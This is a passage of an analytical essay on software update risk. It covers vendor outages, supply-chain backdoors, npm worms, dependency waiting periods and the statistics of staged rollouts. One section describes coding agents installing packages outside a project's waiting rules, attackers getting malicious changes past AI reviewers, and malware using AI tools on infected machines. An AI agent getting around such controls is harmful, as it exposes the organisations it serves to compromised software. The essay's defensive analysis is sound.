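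The task worked through the list gradually, and by the time an engineer stopped it after 50 minutes, it had withdrawn about 1,100 of 4,306 blocks, or 25%. Deleting all of them at once would have taken every customer using the service offline. The gradual pace limited the damage only because a person noticed the problem and ended the task. Restoring the blocks took until 23:03, more than five hours after the deletions began, because the task had also deleted some customers' settings, which Cloudflare had to send back to all its servers. Tuber and Trumic put the total at 6 hours 7 minutes, an hour more than their own timeline shows.

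Cloudflare finished the programme, *Code Orange*, in May 2026, after a target of the end of March. According to its completion notice, changes to internal settings now go out in stages "in most cases". A new system called Snapstone packages each change, releases it gradually and reverses it if servers start to fail. If a server cannot read a new file, it keeps using the old one, which would have prevented the November outage. Cloudflare also splits some services by type of customer and updates those used by non-paying customers first. This limits the harm to paying customers but puts more of the risk on non-paying customers, who have not agreed to it beyond using a free product.

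Cloudflare still releases quickly with staging. Its engineers started more than 50 releases of one staged service within a week. On 7 April, more than 200 staff tested whether they could reach their tools in an emergency, but the exercise did not test whether Snapstone would catch a bad setting. Because changes are staged only "in most cases", some still reach every server at once. Cloudflare has nevertheless told outsiders more than CrowdStrike has, including about an outage that its own reforms caused.

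| Outage | Purpose of the change | Reach | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| CrowdStrike, 19 July 2024 | Routine: gather data on possible new attack methods | 8.5 million Windows machines | File live for 78 minutes, repairs over ten days or more |
| Cloudflare, 18 November 2025 | Routine: tighten access to a database | Most of its core traffic | About 3 hours, with after-effects until 17:06 |
| Cloudflare, 5 December 2025 | Emergency: support a defence against the React flaw | 28% of its web traffic | 25 minutes |
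| Cloudflare, 20 February 2026 | Repair programme: automate a manual task | 25% of customer-owned address blocks | About 5 hours |

CrowdStrike's bad file was live for about three times as long as Cloudflare's December change, but its effects lasted hundreds of times longer. Cloudflare could undo its mistake remotely because it ran the broken servers and could still reach them. CrowdStrike's file was on its customers' machines, which CrowdStrike couldn't repair remotely. A supplier in that position has more reason to release updates slowly, even if it is just as good at detecting problems.

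### The price of waiting an hour

Both companies had a slower way to release updates and used the faster one. The faster one is useful because some updates block attacks that are already under way. Whether it was justified for these changes depends on what each company would have lost by sending them to a few machines first and waiting an hour.

CrowdStrike would have given up very little if customers had received the file an hour later, since its purpose was to gather data on possible new attack techniques. After the outage, the company stopped sending channel files altogether and planned to resume on 7 August, 19 days after the outage, according to the Center for Internet Security's *Guidance for CrowdStrike Windows Outage* (2024). The company had little choice, and nobody can count the attacks that newer files might have caught during the pause. Still, it would be odd to accept a pause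 of nearly three weeks but consider an hour's delay too long for a routine file.

CrowdStrike could object that it can't always tell in advance which files will be urgent, because attackers may start using a seemingly theoretical technique within hours. That justifies keeping an emergency path that someone must decide to use, but not sending every routine file through it.

In November, Cloudflare had a stronger case for updating quickly, because bots change their behaviour to avoid detection. But its servers already had a working file from five minutes earlier. Cloudflare itself concluded that falling back on validated defaults would, at worst, have lost the model's latest fine-tuning.

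December is the hard case because attackers were already using the React flaw. That was a reason to hurry only one of the two changes, since switching off the testing tool protected nobody. If Cloudflare had switched it off on a few servers first, those servers would have started returning errors, and the engineers could have reversed the change before it spread. Instead, the change reached every server within a minute, and the alarms went off three minutes after the release. Even a 15-minute rollout would have given the engineers time to stop it partway.

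The larger inspection limit did protect people, so delaying it by an hour would have done some harm. If the rollout could not continue until the tool was off, staging the tool's removal would have delayed the limit too. The amount of harm depends on how many attacks were too large for the old limit of 128 kilobytes. Cloudflare's *React2Shell and related RSC vulnerabilities threat brief* records about 582 million requests that triggered its React rules between 3 and 11 December, or roughly 3 million an hour. Since 99% of them were smaller than 66.5 kilobytes, at most about 30,000 an hour were too large for the old limit.

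That ceiling could be too high or too low. Many of the requests came from security companies scanning for vulnerable servers, not from attackers, but the count also leaves out any request that slipped past the rules, as a padded attack was designed to do. Each request was dangerous only if the website behind it still ran an unpatched version of React two days after the patch came out. But an intruder who got in during that hour could have stayed for months, whereas the outage was over in 25 minutes. Balancing the two risks would take a separate calculation. The risk of intrusion was a good reason to release the larger limit within hours, as Cloudflare was already doing in stages, but it did not justify turning off a testing tool on every server in the world at once.

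## Attackers inside the update channel

CrowdStrike and Cloudflare damaged their customers' systems by accident. An attacker who controls an update channel can do the same on purpose, or use it more quietly, for instance to read customers' files for months. Customers have already agreed to run whatever arrives through the channel, often on machines that can reach most of their network. An attacker who breaks into the company that updates 100 banks' file-transfer servers can get into all of them without breaking into each bank separately.

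A valid digital signature on an update shows that the file left the vendor's release system and that nobody has altered it since, but not that it was safe when the vendor signed it. Customers who check signatures can therefore still install a malicious update. If every customer installs every update as soon as it is released, they all run a malicious one before anybody has had time to examine it.

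### SolarWinds: a backdoor with a valid signature

The American company SolarWinds sells Orion, a program that organisations use to monitor their networks. Intruders got into the system that automatically builds Orion and, according to SecurityWeek, began testing in October 2019 whether they could insert their own code. They sent altered updates to customers between March and June 2020. CrowdStrike later analysed the program the intruders had used to add a backdoor (a hidden way into a machine) to Orion during the build (Rapid7, 2021).

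SolarWinds signed the updates after attackers had inserted the backdoor, so a customer who checked the signature, as NIST advises, would have found nothing wrong. According to a report by the security company FireEye, now hosted by Google Cloud, the backdoor lay dormant for up to two weeks, then contacted outside servers and collected commands that let the attackers copy and run files. NetSec.News reports that FireEye also found the backdoor disguised this traffic as that of SolarWinds' Orion software.

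SolarWinds notified about 33,000 Orion customers and at first believed that fewer than 18,000 had used the altered versions (SecurityWeek). The 18,000 figure, the best known from the attack, counts downloads. In *an investigative update of the cyberattack*, SolarWinds estimated that the attackers had hacked fewer than 100 customers. Many had downloaded the update without installing it, and others ran Orion on networks cut off from the internet, where the backdoor could not reach its operators (The Record's *solarwinds says fewer than 100 customers were impacted by supply chain attack*). The US government counted roughly 100 companies and nine federal agencies. By either count, the attackers hacked fewer than 1% of the customers who had downloaded the backdoor.

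A staged rollout would probably have missed the SolarWinds backdoor. Suppose the company had sent the March update to a canary group of 180 customers and watched them for three days. The backdoor could have stayed dormant throughout, and nothing would have crashed. Watching for a month would have outlasted the dormant period, but the group would have included, on average, only about one customer that the attackers later entered, and the attackers were trying not to be noticed.

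Delaying updates would not have helped much either. FireEye found the backdoor while investigating a break-in at its own offices and told SolarWinds in December 2020, about nine months after the first altered updates (CSIS's *Lessons Learned from a Cyberattack*). A customer who installed every update six months late would have installed the March version in September, three months before that warning. The backdoor was not especially well hidden. Pearce's *Malware Analysis Report for SolarWinds.Orion.Core.BusinessLayer.dll*, from Los Alamos National Laboratory, describes roughly 4,000 lines of lightly disguised code. Thousands of other organisations had a copy, but apparently none of them analysed it. Customers whose Orion servers could not connect to the internet were safe however quickly they installed the update.

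### NotPetya and XZ Utils

In 2017 attackers used the same kind of access to destroy data. They added a backdoor to M.E.Doc, a Ukrainian accounting program, and used it to install NotPetya, which wipes computers, on customers' machines. NotPetya then spread inside company networks, so a multinational could lose computers around the world through one office in Ukraine. The chairman of the Danish shipping company Maersk said the following January that the company had reinstalled about 4,000 servers and 45,000 PCs. Tom Bossert, a former White House homeland security adviser, later put the total damage at about $10 billion. A slow rollout of the accounting update would have given little warning here too, because the attackers added the backdoor before they used it to destroy data.

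The 2024 case of XZ Utils, a set of data-compression tools found in most Linux systems, ended better. According to *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* (Tanaka, Tsuchida et al., 2026), the attacker spent a long time winning the trust of the project's maintainer and then released versions containing a backdoor. These were official releases, made by someone authorized to make them.

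Most Linux users get such releases through a distribution, a complete system that a group such as Debian or Fedora assembles from thousands of projects. In Debian, a new version enters the "unstable" edition first and moves to "testing" after 2 to 10 days, while the "stable" edition gets its updates through a separate process (Nesbitt 2026, *package managers need to cool down*). Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, wondered why logins on a test machine were taking half a second longer than they should, and found the XZ Utils backdoor in late March 2024, about five weeks after the first altered release. By then, the altered version had reached the early editions of several distributions, but not the stable editions that most servers run.

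Slow distribution limited the harm, but only because the delay was long. The backdoor got through the wait of 2 to 10 days before "testing", and only the months before the next stable release kept it off ordinary servers. Limiting the harm also depended on one curious engineer who was running the early version. If the backdoor had been half a second faster, it might have reached the stable editions too.

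### Worms in the package registries

Programmers get most of their open-source libraries from registries such as npm, for JavaScript, and PyPI, for Python. Registries have no equivalent of Debian's stages. A new version is available worldwide within seconds of its upload, as Nesbitt points out, and update tools fetch it soon afterwards. The most common of these is Dependabot, a GitHub tool that proposes updates to a project's libraries. Tanaka and colleagues cite earlier research in which 56% of Dependabot schedules checked for updates daily and other automatic tools merged about 8% of its proposals.

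Since 2025 attackers have exploited this speed with worms. The Shai-Hulud worm appeared that year and spread through stolen npm accounts, and a second wave followed in November (Cloudsmith's *your upstream is not your friend*). The worm steals the credentials of developers who install an infected package and uses them to publish infected versions of those developers' own packages. By October 2026 Trent considered such attacks ordinary (*Self-Propagating Supply-Chain Worms Are Now Routine*).

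Attackers inside the update channel move very fast. On 11 May 2026 they published 84 malicious package files in six minutes, and by the end of the day Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, had documented 373 malicious versions of 169 npm packages. On 4 August a worm nicknamed ChainDrop started from one maintainer's account at 09:02 UTC, according to Datadog Security Labs, and by 13:20 it had reached 433 more packages (StepSecurity). The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Ongoing npm Supply Chain Attack Affecting Keyv and Related Packages ("Shai-Hulud" Worm)* (2026) reports more than 1,300 compromised versions, of packages with a combined 2 billion downloads a month. The download figure shows how widely people use the packages, not how many machines the worm infected. Unit 42 saw it running in ten environments.

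ChainDrop's first infected versions came from the maintainer's own release system with valid signatures (Expel's *ChainDrop*), as SolarWinds' had. The same thing had happened in April to the German software company SAP. Intruders took over the automatic process that published some of its packages, and SAP said this was possible because publishing needed no manual approval (Snyk's *bun based stealer hits sap cap js mbt npm packages*).

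### Waiting before installing

In November 2025 the programmer William Woodruff proposed a simple defence that he called a dependency cooldown. Willison (2025) summarised and endorsed it. An organisation waits until a new version has been public for some days before installing it, because by then someone will usually have found and removed a malicious one. Eight of the ten attacks Woodruff looked at lasted less than a week.

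Toolmakers adopted waiting periods quickly. By Nesbitt's count, five JavaScript package managers added one within about six months. Dependabot has offered one since July 2025 and made three days the default a year later (GitHub, 2026, in *Dependabot version updates introduce default package cooldown*). Composer, PHP's package manager, took until October 2026 to add one, because publishers could influence the release date it recorded, and a waiting period is useless if the attacker can choose the date (Shocm, 2026, in *Composer 2.11 Cooldown Policy*).

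The length of the wait has mostly been a guess. Among the popular GitHub projects that Tanaka and colleagues examined, 64% of the general delays set in Dependabot were seven days. Many projects adopted the feature because of a warning from a security-checking tool, and one such tool, zizmor, flags any delay under seven days by default. According to the abstract for an October 2026 conference talk listed by OpenSSF (2026), an open-source security foundation, nobody had yet done an evidence-based analysis of the right setting.

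*A Difference Without a Distinction* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) has the best data so far. It reconstructs 12 attacks between 2018 and 2026 in which attackers used stolen credentials to publish malicious versions of existing packages. The 41 malicious releases stayed online for a median of 3.1 hours. The affected packages included axios, a JavaScript library with over 100 million downloads a week, which an attacker hijacked in March 2026. Waiting one day to install new releases would have kept out 36 of the 41, and waiting seven days would have kept out 40. Three days would have worked as well as seven, since none of those 40 stayed online for more than 2.5 days. The removal time of the remaining release is unknown.

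Santos-Grueiro also checked how soon public advisories appeared for a census of 4,229 malicious npm versions. Waiting looks less effective here, as 76% had an advisory after a day, 83% after a week and 90% after a month. These shares probably understate how well waiting works, because advisories often appear after the registry has already removed the package. Both datasets omit undiscovered attacks, which makes waiting look more effective than it is.

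| Attack | Time until someone caught it | Stopped by a one-day wait | Stopped by a seven-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| SolarWinds | about nine months | no | no |
| XZ Utils | about five weeks | no | no |
| Santos-Grueiro: 41 hijacked releases | median 3.1 hours | 36 | 40 |
| Santos-Grueiro: 4,229 malicious npm versions | not measured directly | about 76% | about 83% |

Waiting therefore works against attacks that must happen quickly, such as worms or the use of a stolen password that its owner will soon change, but it does little against patient attackers. Arghire (2026), in *Long-Running NPM Malware Campaign Accumulates 40,000 Downloads*, describes eight malicious npm packages that attackers had published since August 2023 and that became known only in October 2026.

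### What waiting costs, and who goes first

A waiting period for updates mostly holds back harmless releases. *Nothing Installs at Our Company Until It's a Week Old* (Jurković, 2026) reports that one company's seven-day rule refused 71 downloads in its first 12 days, and that the ones Jurković looked at were all ordinary releases. Delaying a release that contains a security fix leaves users exposed, and attackers start using some flaws within a day of the flaws' publication.

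Toolmakers have dealt with this by making exceptions for security updates. Dependabot, Renovate and Hex now lift the wait when someone publishes an advisory (Nesbitt, 2026, in *Package Manager Trends*). But a fix that the vendor never announces still waits the full term.

Stricter checks on a release's origin can also block a real fix. The package manager pnpm has an optional rule that refuses a version if its proof of origin is weaker than that of earlier versions. Santos-Grueiro tried the rule on the 1,000 most popular npm packages, and 16 would not install. In 14 cases the cause was a single security fix to the semver library, which a maintainer had published by hand. The rule would have flagged 17 of the 41 malicious releases, fewer than half as many as a one-day wait would have kept out.

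The other objection is about fairness. Paterson, in *Dependency cooldowns turn you into a free-rider*, argues that people who wait rely on people who don't to be hacked first and raise the alarm. Woodruff's figures come from a period when hardly anyone waited, and insanitybit (2025), in *on dependency cooldowns*, replies that nobody knows how long the same attacks would have lasted if everyone had waited.

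How much this matters depends on who finds the malware. One reply in quad's forum thread, *Dependency cooldowns are unfair; we should use phased rollouts instead*, was that security companies find it by scanning new releases, because a discovery is good advertising. Scanning doesn't depend on anyone installing the release, so it would work just as well if everybody waited. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, likewise recommends a one-day wait to give scanners time, since they cannot analyse a package before its publication. A median of 3.1 hours fits this account. But FireEye discovered the SolarWinds attack as one of its victims, and Freund made his discovery as a user. In cases like theirs, a universal wait would only postpone the discovery. It could even make the damage more correlated. If 100 banks all wait exactly seven days and no scanner has detected the malware, all 100 install the malicious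 version on the eighth day.

Paterson would put the delay at the registry instead, in an upload queue like Debian's. Scanners and volunteers could test a new version there for a few days before anyone could install it normally. The registry would also notify a project's maintainers of each queued release, which would immediately alert a maintainer whose account had been stolen. That would address all 12 of Santos-Grueiro's attacks, but not XZ Utils, where the attacker was a maintainer. A queue also delays fixes for everyone, so it needs staff who can decide which releases to let through early. Paterson suggests charging companies for quicker review.

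### When AI agents write, approve and install

An AI agent that keeps software up to date can check for new versions far more often than a person would. Suppose a malicious release is available for 3.1 hours, and each of 100 banks checks once a day, at a random time, and installs the newest version. About 13 of them will install the malicious release. If each bank has an agent that checks every hour, all 100 will. If the agents must wait one day after a release before installing it, and they obey that rule, none of the banks will install it, however often the agents check.

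Coding agents may not observe a waiting period, which is usually a setting in a particular project or tool. Paterson notes that one installation made outside the project is enough to bypass it. Datadog has acknowledged that it is hard to track which library versions a coding agent is using, according to ActiveState's *beyond dependency cooldowns*, which adds that in many organisations agents now introduce more new libraries than anyone else does. ActiveState sells a controlled source of packages, so it has a reason to stress the problem, but its remedy is sensible. If an agent can reach only a company's own copy of the registry, which applies the wait to everything, the agent's settings don't matter.

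The effect of AI on approving updates is harder to judge. The attackers in the SAP case got through because no person had to approve a release, and the obvious fix is to require a person's approval. A vendor that publishes hundreds of fixes a month will be tempted to give that job to a model. A model might do parts of it better, because it can read all 4,000 lines of a backdoor that thousands of customers left unread. But the experiments on correlated errors found that models tend to make the same mistakes, so an attacker who got a malicious change past one vendor's AI reviewer could expect to get it past others. Nobody seems to have reported an attack that succeeded because an AI agent approved the update.

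Attackers have already used AI tools on developers' machines. Unit 42 found that ChainDrop used them to stay on infected computers, and Christian Schneider, in *Dependency cooldowns*, describes earlier malware that used AI tools it found on a victim's machine to explore it. Amazon has warned that generative AI is changing what malicious packages look like, and that attackers are starting to probe AI-based code systems (Udinmwen, 2026, in *Amazon warns AI is giving North Korean hackers a dangerous advantage*). An agent that can both write and publish fixes is therefore worth attacking for its credentials alone. If it also approves its own work, whoever takes it over controls every step before the update reaches customers. A vendor can avoid this by denying publishing rights to the agent that writes the code.

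Seth Larson, who asked Nesbitt to survey the waiting periods, wanted them to give people time to respond to autonomous attacks. ChainDrop reached its 433 packages in a little over four hours, from about 2 a.m. to 6:20 a.m. California time.

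## How staged rollout works and what it catches

In a staged rollout, the operator chooses which machines get an update first. A waiting period protects a customer only if somebody else installs or scans the release first, and nobody decides who that will be. CrowdStrike and Cloudflare both extended staged rollout to more kinds of update after their outages. The method is good at catching faults that appear quickly on ordinary machines, but poor at catching most others.

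### From the first group to the last

The operator starts by dividing its machines into groups. *Gandalf* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2020) describes the order in which Azure, Microsoft's cloud business, updates them. An update goes to a staging environment, then to canary machines, a pilot group, a lightly loaded region and a busier one. It then goes to one region in each pair and later to the other, presumably to keep a bad update from reaching a region and its backup together.

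The canary group limits the damage while the operator finds out whether the update works. Google's chapter *Canarying Releases* gives the example of a release that makes a service fail 20% of requests. If the canary group handles 5% of the traffic, only 1% of all requests fail. That also makes the fault harder to see, since an overall error rate of 1% may look like normal variation. The operator therefore has to compare the canary group with machines still running the old version. Comparing the same machines before and after the update is less reliable, because a Monday release would mean comparing a working day with a weekend.

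The comparison can reveal only what the operator measures. The faulty length check in the file-transfer server refuses files without crashing anything, so an operator who counted only crashes would miss it, while one who counted refused files would see the problem on the first night. Google recommends perhaps a dozen signals at most, chosen for how closely they follow problems that users notice, such as failed requests and slow replies. Meta gives each new service a default set covering processor and memory use, crashes and errors. *Making Deployments Safe at Meta* (KL, Korenkov and colleagues, 2026) reports that most teams never changed the defaults, so improving those did more good overall than helping individual teams write better checks.

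The waiting time between groups varies widely with the kind of update. Tiwari, Srivastava and Chawla (2025), in *Azure Front Door*, describe a Microsoft service similar to Cloudflare's, where new code took two to three weeks to reach every location. Daily updates to attack signatures waited more than 12 hours. Customers' own settings went worldwide in 5 to 10 minutes, because customers of such services expect that. Each wait must also be long enough to collect sufficient data. Davidovich and Chamley, in *Canary analysis*, recommend at least 50 readings of each signal, which takes most of an hour at one reading a minute, and they warn that a full analysis can last several hours.

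After the wait, the operator applies a rule to decide whether to stop the rollout. *Canary Analysis Service* (Davidovič and Beyer, 2018) describes Google's tool, which returns only a pass or fail and fails the whole update if any check fails. The tool's designers deliberately left out a confidence score so that the software sending the update would not have to interpret one. When an update fails at Meta, most systems roll back automatically, while some pause and call an engineer.

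Engineers sometimes bypass the rule. Google's staff have disregarded a failed canary and released a broken version. Google's tool also learns what is normal, so if someone keeps retrying a dangerous update, the tool eventually stops flagging it. At Azure, one team insisted that its update had not caused the failures in its canary regions, and the release manager asked to bypass the stop. The monitoring system stopped the update again in the pilot regions, and the team then found the bug in its own code. In another case, Azure Front Door's safeguards had blocked some faulty data, but on 9 October 2025 engineers bypassed them while cleaning up the data by hand. There was no second warning, and the data disrupted service at about 6% of Azure Front Door's European capacity and 16% of its African capacity.

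Rollback, the last step, needs an intact old version and a machine that still responds, which CrowdStrike's customers did not have. Some operators keep two complete copies of a service so that they can undo an update by moving traffic back to the old copy, but they pay for twice as many machines. Rolling back a security fix also reopens the vulnerability. A bank that removes the faulty length check can process its settlement file but is open to attack again, and attackers can now study the published fix.

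### Rings, flags, regions and exposed machines

Microsoft calls its rollout groups rings. Its security product Defender lets customers assign their own machines to rings, and Microsoft suggests putting lower-valued machines in the early ones. According to CRN's *Microsoft OS Security CVP Weston Is Working With Competitors*, David Weston, who led Windows security, wanted rings to prevent "false assumptions" about things like location and hardware. A ring containing only the vendor's own laptops in one country would encourage them.

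A feature flag is a switch that turns new code on or off without another release. The vendor can install the code everywhere with the flag off, turn it on for 1% of users, and turn it off again in seconds if something breaks. Changing the flag is itself a settings change, so it also needs to be rolled out in stages. Cloudflare's December outage began when engineers used a similar switch on every server at once.

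Updating one region at a time limits the damage even when health checks fail to stop a bad update. On 29 September 2026, according to Microsoft's *Azure status history* (2026), engineers updated an internal service in Azure's Sweden Central region at its busiest time of day. The update emptied the service's caches (stores of recently used data), and traffic to the system behind them rose to about 20 times its normal level. Customers of Azure's AI services there had trouble for almost six hours. Engineers connected the traffic with the update only after service had recovered, but the failure stayed in Sweden Central because the update had gone only to that region.

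For an urgent security fix, an operator might update the most exposed machines first, the opposite of what Microsoft suggests for Defender. A bank, for example, would patch its internet-facing file-transfer server on the first day and its internal ones later. This protects the most likely entry point soonest, but it also means testing the fix on a machine the bank badly needs. A compromise is to try the fix briefly on a few machines of every kind, then update the exposed ones first. Nobody seems to have published a measured comparison of these update orders.

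### The chance of catching a fault

Suppose a fault hits each machine with probability *p*, independently of the others. One machine escapes with probability 1−p, and all *n* machines in the canary group escape with probability (1−p)^n. The chance that the fault shows up on at least one of them is therefore

detection chance = 1−(1−p)^n

If a fault hits 1 machine in 10,000, a canary group of 1,000 has about a 10% chance (1−0.9999^1,000) of including at least one affected machine. A group of 30,000 has about a 95% chance (1−0.9999^30,000). In general, a 95% chance takes roughly 3/*p* machines, where *p* is the fraction of machines the fault hits.

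| Machines the fault hits | Canary group of 1,000 | Canary group of 10,000 | Canary group of 30,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 63% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10% | 63% | 95% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1% | 10% | 26% |

The faults that a small canary group misses are mostly those that break few machines. If CrowdStrike's bad file had crashed 1 machine in 10,000, a canary group of 1,000 would probably have missed it, but the file would have crashed about 850 computers instead of 8.5 million.

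The formula gives the chance that a fault occurs in the group, which is higher than the chance that anyone notices it, because computers also crash for other reasons. If 1 in 1,000 computers crashes on an ordinary day, a canary group of 30,000 will have about 30 crashes without any bad update, give or take five or six. Three extra crashes caused by an update would fall within that normal variation. For extra crashes at the same rate to stand out by three standard deviations, the group would need about 900,000 machines.

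Sorting faults by type reduces this problem. Gandalf, the Azure monitoring system, groups error messages into signatures and compares the count for each signature with a forecast from the previous 30 days. A new error stands out after a few cases because its normal count is close to zero. Gandalf also discounts faults that were already occurring before the update arrived. Without that step, its share of correct alarms would have been 8.7% lower.

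Adding more checks doesn't solve the problem, because each one can also raise a false alarm. If ten independent checks each fail 1% of the time on a healthy update, and one failure stops the rollout, the operator will stop 1−0.99^10, or nearly 10%, of healthy updates. With 50 checks it will stop about 39%. KL and colleagues found that engineers who saw mostly false alarms stopped investigating them, and that every needless stop lengthened the queue of updates behind it.

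### Faults that pass every stage

The formula assumes that the canary machines are a random sample of all machines, which they seldom are. Suppose 1 machine in 10,000 has a particular network card, a fault breaks all of those machines and no others, and the vendor's canary group is 30,000 staff laptops without that card. The formula gives a 95% chance of detecting the fault, but the actual chance is zero.

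Machines belonging to the same customer also tend to be set up alike. If the group of 30,000 machines consists of 30 customers with 1,000 identical machines each, and the fault depends on a setting that 1 customer in 10,000 uses, the group has the same chance of catching the fault as 30 independently configured machines, about 0.3%. Similarly, if one bank in 100 uses 70-character file names, a canary group of ten randomly chosen banks catches the faulty length check one time in ten. A vendor can catch more of these faults by asking customers how they use the product and including a few with unusual setups than by adding more typical customers.

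Compatibility problems of this sort were among the most common that Gandalf caught. One update to Azure's disk service ran without trouble until late in the rollout, when it reached a region in the south of France and exposed an incompatibility with another component. Gandalf stopped the update after it had affected three customer subscriptions. The problem hadn't appeared on the canary machines, so catching it depended on releasing the update region by region and continuing to monitor it.

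Other faults take longer to appear. Gandalf runs a fast check covering the first hour after each update and a slower one covering 30 days. Li and colleagues say that most catastrophic problems at Azure appear within the first hour. But one update to Azure's network software crashed machines 24 to 72 hours after it arrived, too late for the fast check to catch. The crashes happened because a script had skipped one version of the hardware. Even the 30-day check would miss the log file that fills the file-transfer server's disk after five months.

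A staged rollout can also miss a fault if nothing triggers it during the rollout. On 29 May 2025 Google added new code to the system that checks requests to its cloud services, and released it region by region. The faulty part ran only after a certain kind of policy change, so it never ran during the rollout. According to Google's report, which Willison (2025) quotes, the code had neither proper error handling nor a feature flag. A policy change on 12 June triggered the fault, and Google's cloud and office products began returning errors. The blog post *Quick takes on the GCP public incident write-up* (Surfing Complexity, 2025) describes such releases as planting land mines in one region after another. A feature flag would have helped only if engineers had then tested the code with the flag on.

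The delay at Azure Front Door on 29 October 2025 was much shorter but did more harm. A faulty set of customer settings passed the health checks at every stage because the servers reported success before running a background clean-up task, which then crashed them. By then the settings had reached the whole network and replaced the saved "last known good" copy that automatic rollback relied on. Reloading the settings from scratch took about four and a half hours. Microsoft then made the servers finish all processing before reporting success, so that a bad file should show up within ten seconds at each stage. It also lengthened the worldwide rollout to about 45 minutes. Most of the gain probably comes from the first change, because a longer wait helps little if the servers report success before the fault occurs.

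A small rollout stage can also miss a fault that appears only under heavy load. Suppose each updated server sends ten times as many queries to a database that all the servers share. When 1% of the servers are updated, the database gets 9% more queries and can handle them. When all the servers are updated, it gets ten times as many and fails. Google advises against testing at quiet hours for this reason, although a failure at a busy hour affects the most customers. Sweden Central had both problems in September.

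An operator can also undo a staged rollout by accident. In 2026 Microsoft temporarily paused operating-system updates for a group of Azure network gateways, which connect customers' networks to the cloud. When the pause expired on 30 September, many of the updates resumed within a short time, and the restarting gateways overloaded the systems that supply their settings. Each gateway has a twin that can take over, but the health check approved restarted gateways before they had their settings back, so the rollout moved on to the twin too early. Customers in more than 30 regions had trouble at some point over nearly six hours. Some gateways recovered by themselves after about 30 minutes by loading a locally saved copy of their old settings. Pausing updates may lead to a larger, riskier release later.

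A bad change can cause harm before the rollout starts, when there is no canary group to watch. *FIRE* (2026) describes tests that replay real requests against a proposed change while engineers are still reviewing it. Those requests can reach databases and other services that live customers use.

### Measured results

Gandalf has the most detailed published record, though it is now old. During 2018 it caught 155 critical failures in updates to the software on machines that host Azure's customers. Its precision, the share of its alarms that were correct, was 92.4%. Li and colleagues report 100% recall, but they counted a bad update as missed only if it caused a high-impact outage, so smaller faults may have got through. Of the updates it flagged as suspicious, Gandalf stopped 99.2% before they reached full production. This figure measures how early it raised alarms and leaves out any bad updates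 it missed.

Li and colleagues give raw counts for the services that manage Azure. Gandalf raised 39 alarms over about 1,200 regional updates, and two were false, so its precision was 37 out of 39, or 94.9%. It also missed two real faults, so its recall by the usual definition was also 94.9%, not the 99.8% in the paper. The higher figure matches the share of all 1,200 updates that Gandalf did not wrongly approve, and most of those updates had no faults. A recall of 95% is still impressive, but it counts only the faults that somebody eventually found.

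Google's evidence is less exact. Davidovič and Beyer estimated that Google's canary tool, which evaluated hundreds of thousands of changes a day, had "likely prevented hundreds" of outages serious enough for a formal review. Teams that didn't use it had more such outages, but those teams may have differed in other ways. Waze, the navigation company that Google owns, estimated that canaries can prevent a quarter of the incidents on its services. If that is roughly right, canaries don't prevent the other three quarters, some of which are unrelated to updates.

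In Meta's newer study, a year of work on health checks cut the false positive rate from 12.1% to 2.7%, and two senior engineers who reviewed 500 failed checks broadly confirmed the result. Making checks less sensitive also reduces false alarms, but it can let real faults through, a danger KL and colleagues acknowledge. They tried to avoid it by replaying each proposed check against 30 days of past data that included known incidents, but they published no overall figure for missed faults.

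There are even fewer numbers on AI-written code. CloudKitchens, a company that runs kitchens for food delivery, sends over 80% of its service releases through a canary group. In *Deployment Confidence in Era of AI Coding*, Dauginis and Chen expect that protection to matter more as models write more of the company's code, though careful human review had so far prevented any drop in quality. A canary group tests what an update does, so it should work as well for an AI-written fix as for a human one. It will miss mistakes that don't make a server misbehave, such as a fix that leaves open a second route to the flaw.

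Almost all of this evidence comes from companies describing their own systems, and hardly any of it comes from controlled experiments. Google's team considered ignoring some failed canaries to see what happened, but decided that the size of an outage depends on too many other things for the result to be clear. The experiment would also have meant releasing updates that the tool had flagged as bad. A safer test is to plant known faults in updates and count how many the checks stop. Davidovich and Chamley recommend something similar for new canary systems, which they suggest testing first on a version with a deliberate fault and then on two identical versions, where the system should find no difference. Results of this kind for a large vendor, or a count of how many bad Windows updates Microsoft's rings have stopped, would be more informative than more accounts of successful rollouts.

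### Guidance after the CrowdStrike outage

In October 2024, CISA, the FBI and Australia's cyber security centre published *Safe Software Deployment*, a guide for companies that send updates to customers (CISA, 2024). The Australian centre's introduction to the guide refers to the CrowdStrike outage (ASD's ACSC, 2024). The guide recommends the sequence that careful operators already followed: test the update, install it on the company's own machines, release it to a small group of customers, and widen the rollout gradually, with a way to stop it in an emergency. It covers settings as well as code, which addresses the gap that let CrowdStrike's file through. It also tells vendors to treat near misses as real incidents and to have senior managers approve the emergency plan at least once a year.

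The guide sets no group sizes or waiting times, saying that these will vary and that each company should set its own standards. Its advice on who controls the timing is slightly inconsistent. It tells vendors to let customers control when they receive updates, but warns customers that staying a version or two behind leaves security holes open. CISA and its partners would resolve this by having vendors improve their release process until customers trust it enough to stop delaying updates. For urgent security fixes, they say only that vendors should consider the appropriate speed.

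Microsoft could go further than the government guide, which is advice, because it controls which security companies belong to its partner programme, the Microsoft Virus Initiative. Microsoft's *The Windows Resiliency Initiative* (2025) announced that, as a condition of membership, companies must release security product updates gradually, use rings, monitor the results and test their incident response procedures. As worded, the rule sets no minimum canary group size or waiting time. Microsoft also makes members sign a non-disclosure agreement, so customers may find it hard to learn how a given vendor interprets the rule.

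### What attackers learn from the first release

Staging the rollout of a security fix is riskier than staging an ordinary feature, which does little more than delay it, because the first customer to receive the fix may be an attacker or may pass it to one. Brumley, Poosankam and colleagues demonstrated the danger in *Automatic Patch-Based Exploit Generation is Possible* (2008). Their software compared the old and new versions of five Microsoft programs, using patches from Windows Update, and automatically generated an input that exploited the flaw each patch had fixed. They concluded that distributing a patch over a long period may let its first recipients attack the many machines still waiting for it. Their method did not work on every program.

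Suppose a vendor sends a fix to 1% of a million machines on Monday morning, expands to 10% on Tuesday and 50% on Wednesday, and finishes on Thursday. If an attacker needs nine hours to build a working exploit, as in the case that Dream's researchers watched, it is ready on Monday evening, when 990,000 machines are still unpatched. After Tuesday's stage 900,000 remain unpatched, and after Wednesday's 500,000. Shrinking the first, or canary, group would not slow the attacker, who needs only one copy of the fix.

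Feature flags don't help either. A vendor can install the new length check on every machine with the flag off and turn the check on in stages, but attackers can read the code as soon as it arrives, before it protects anyone.

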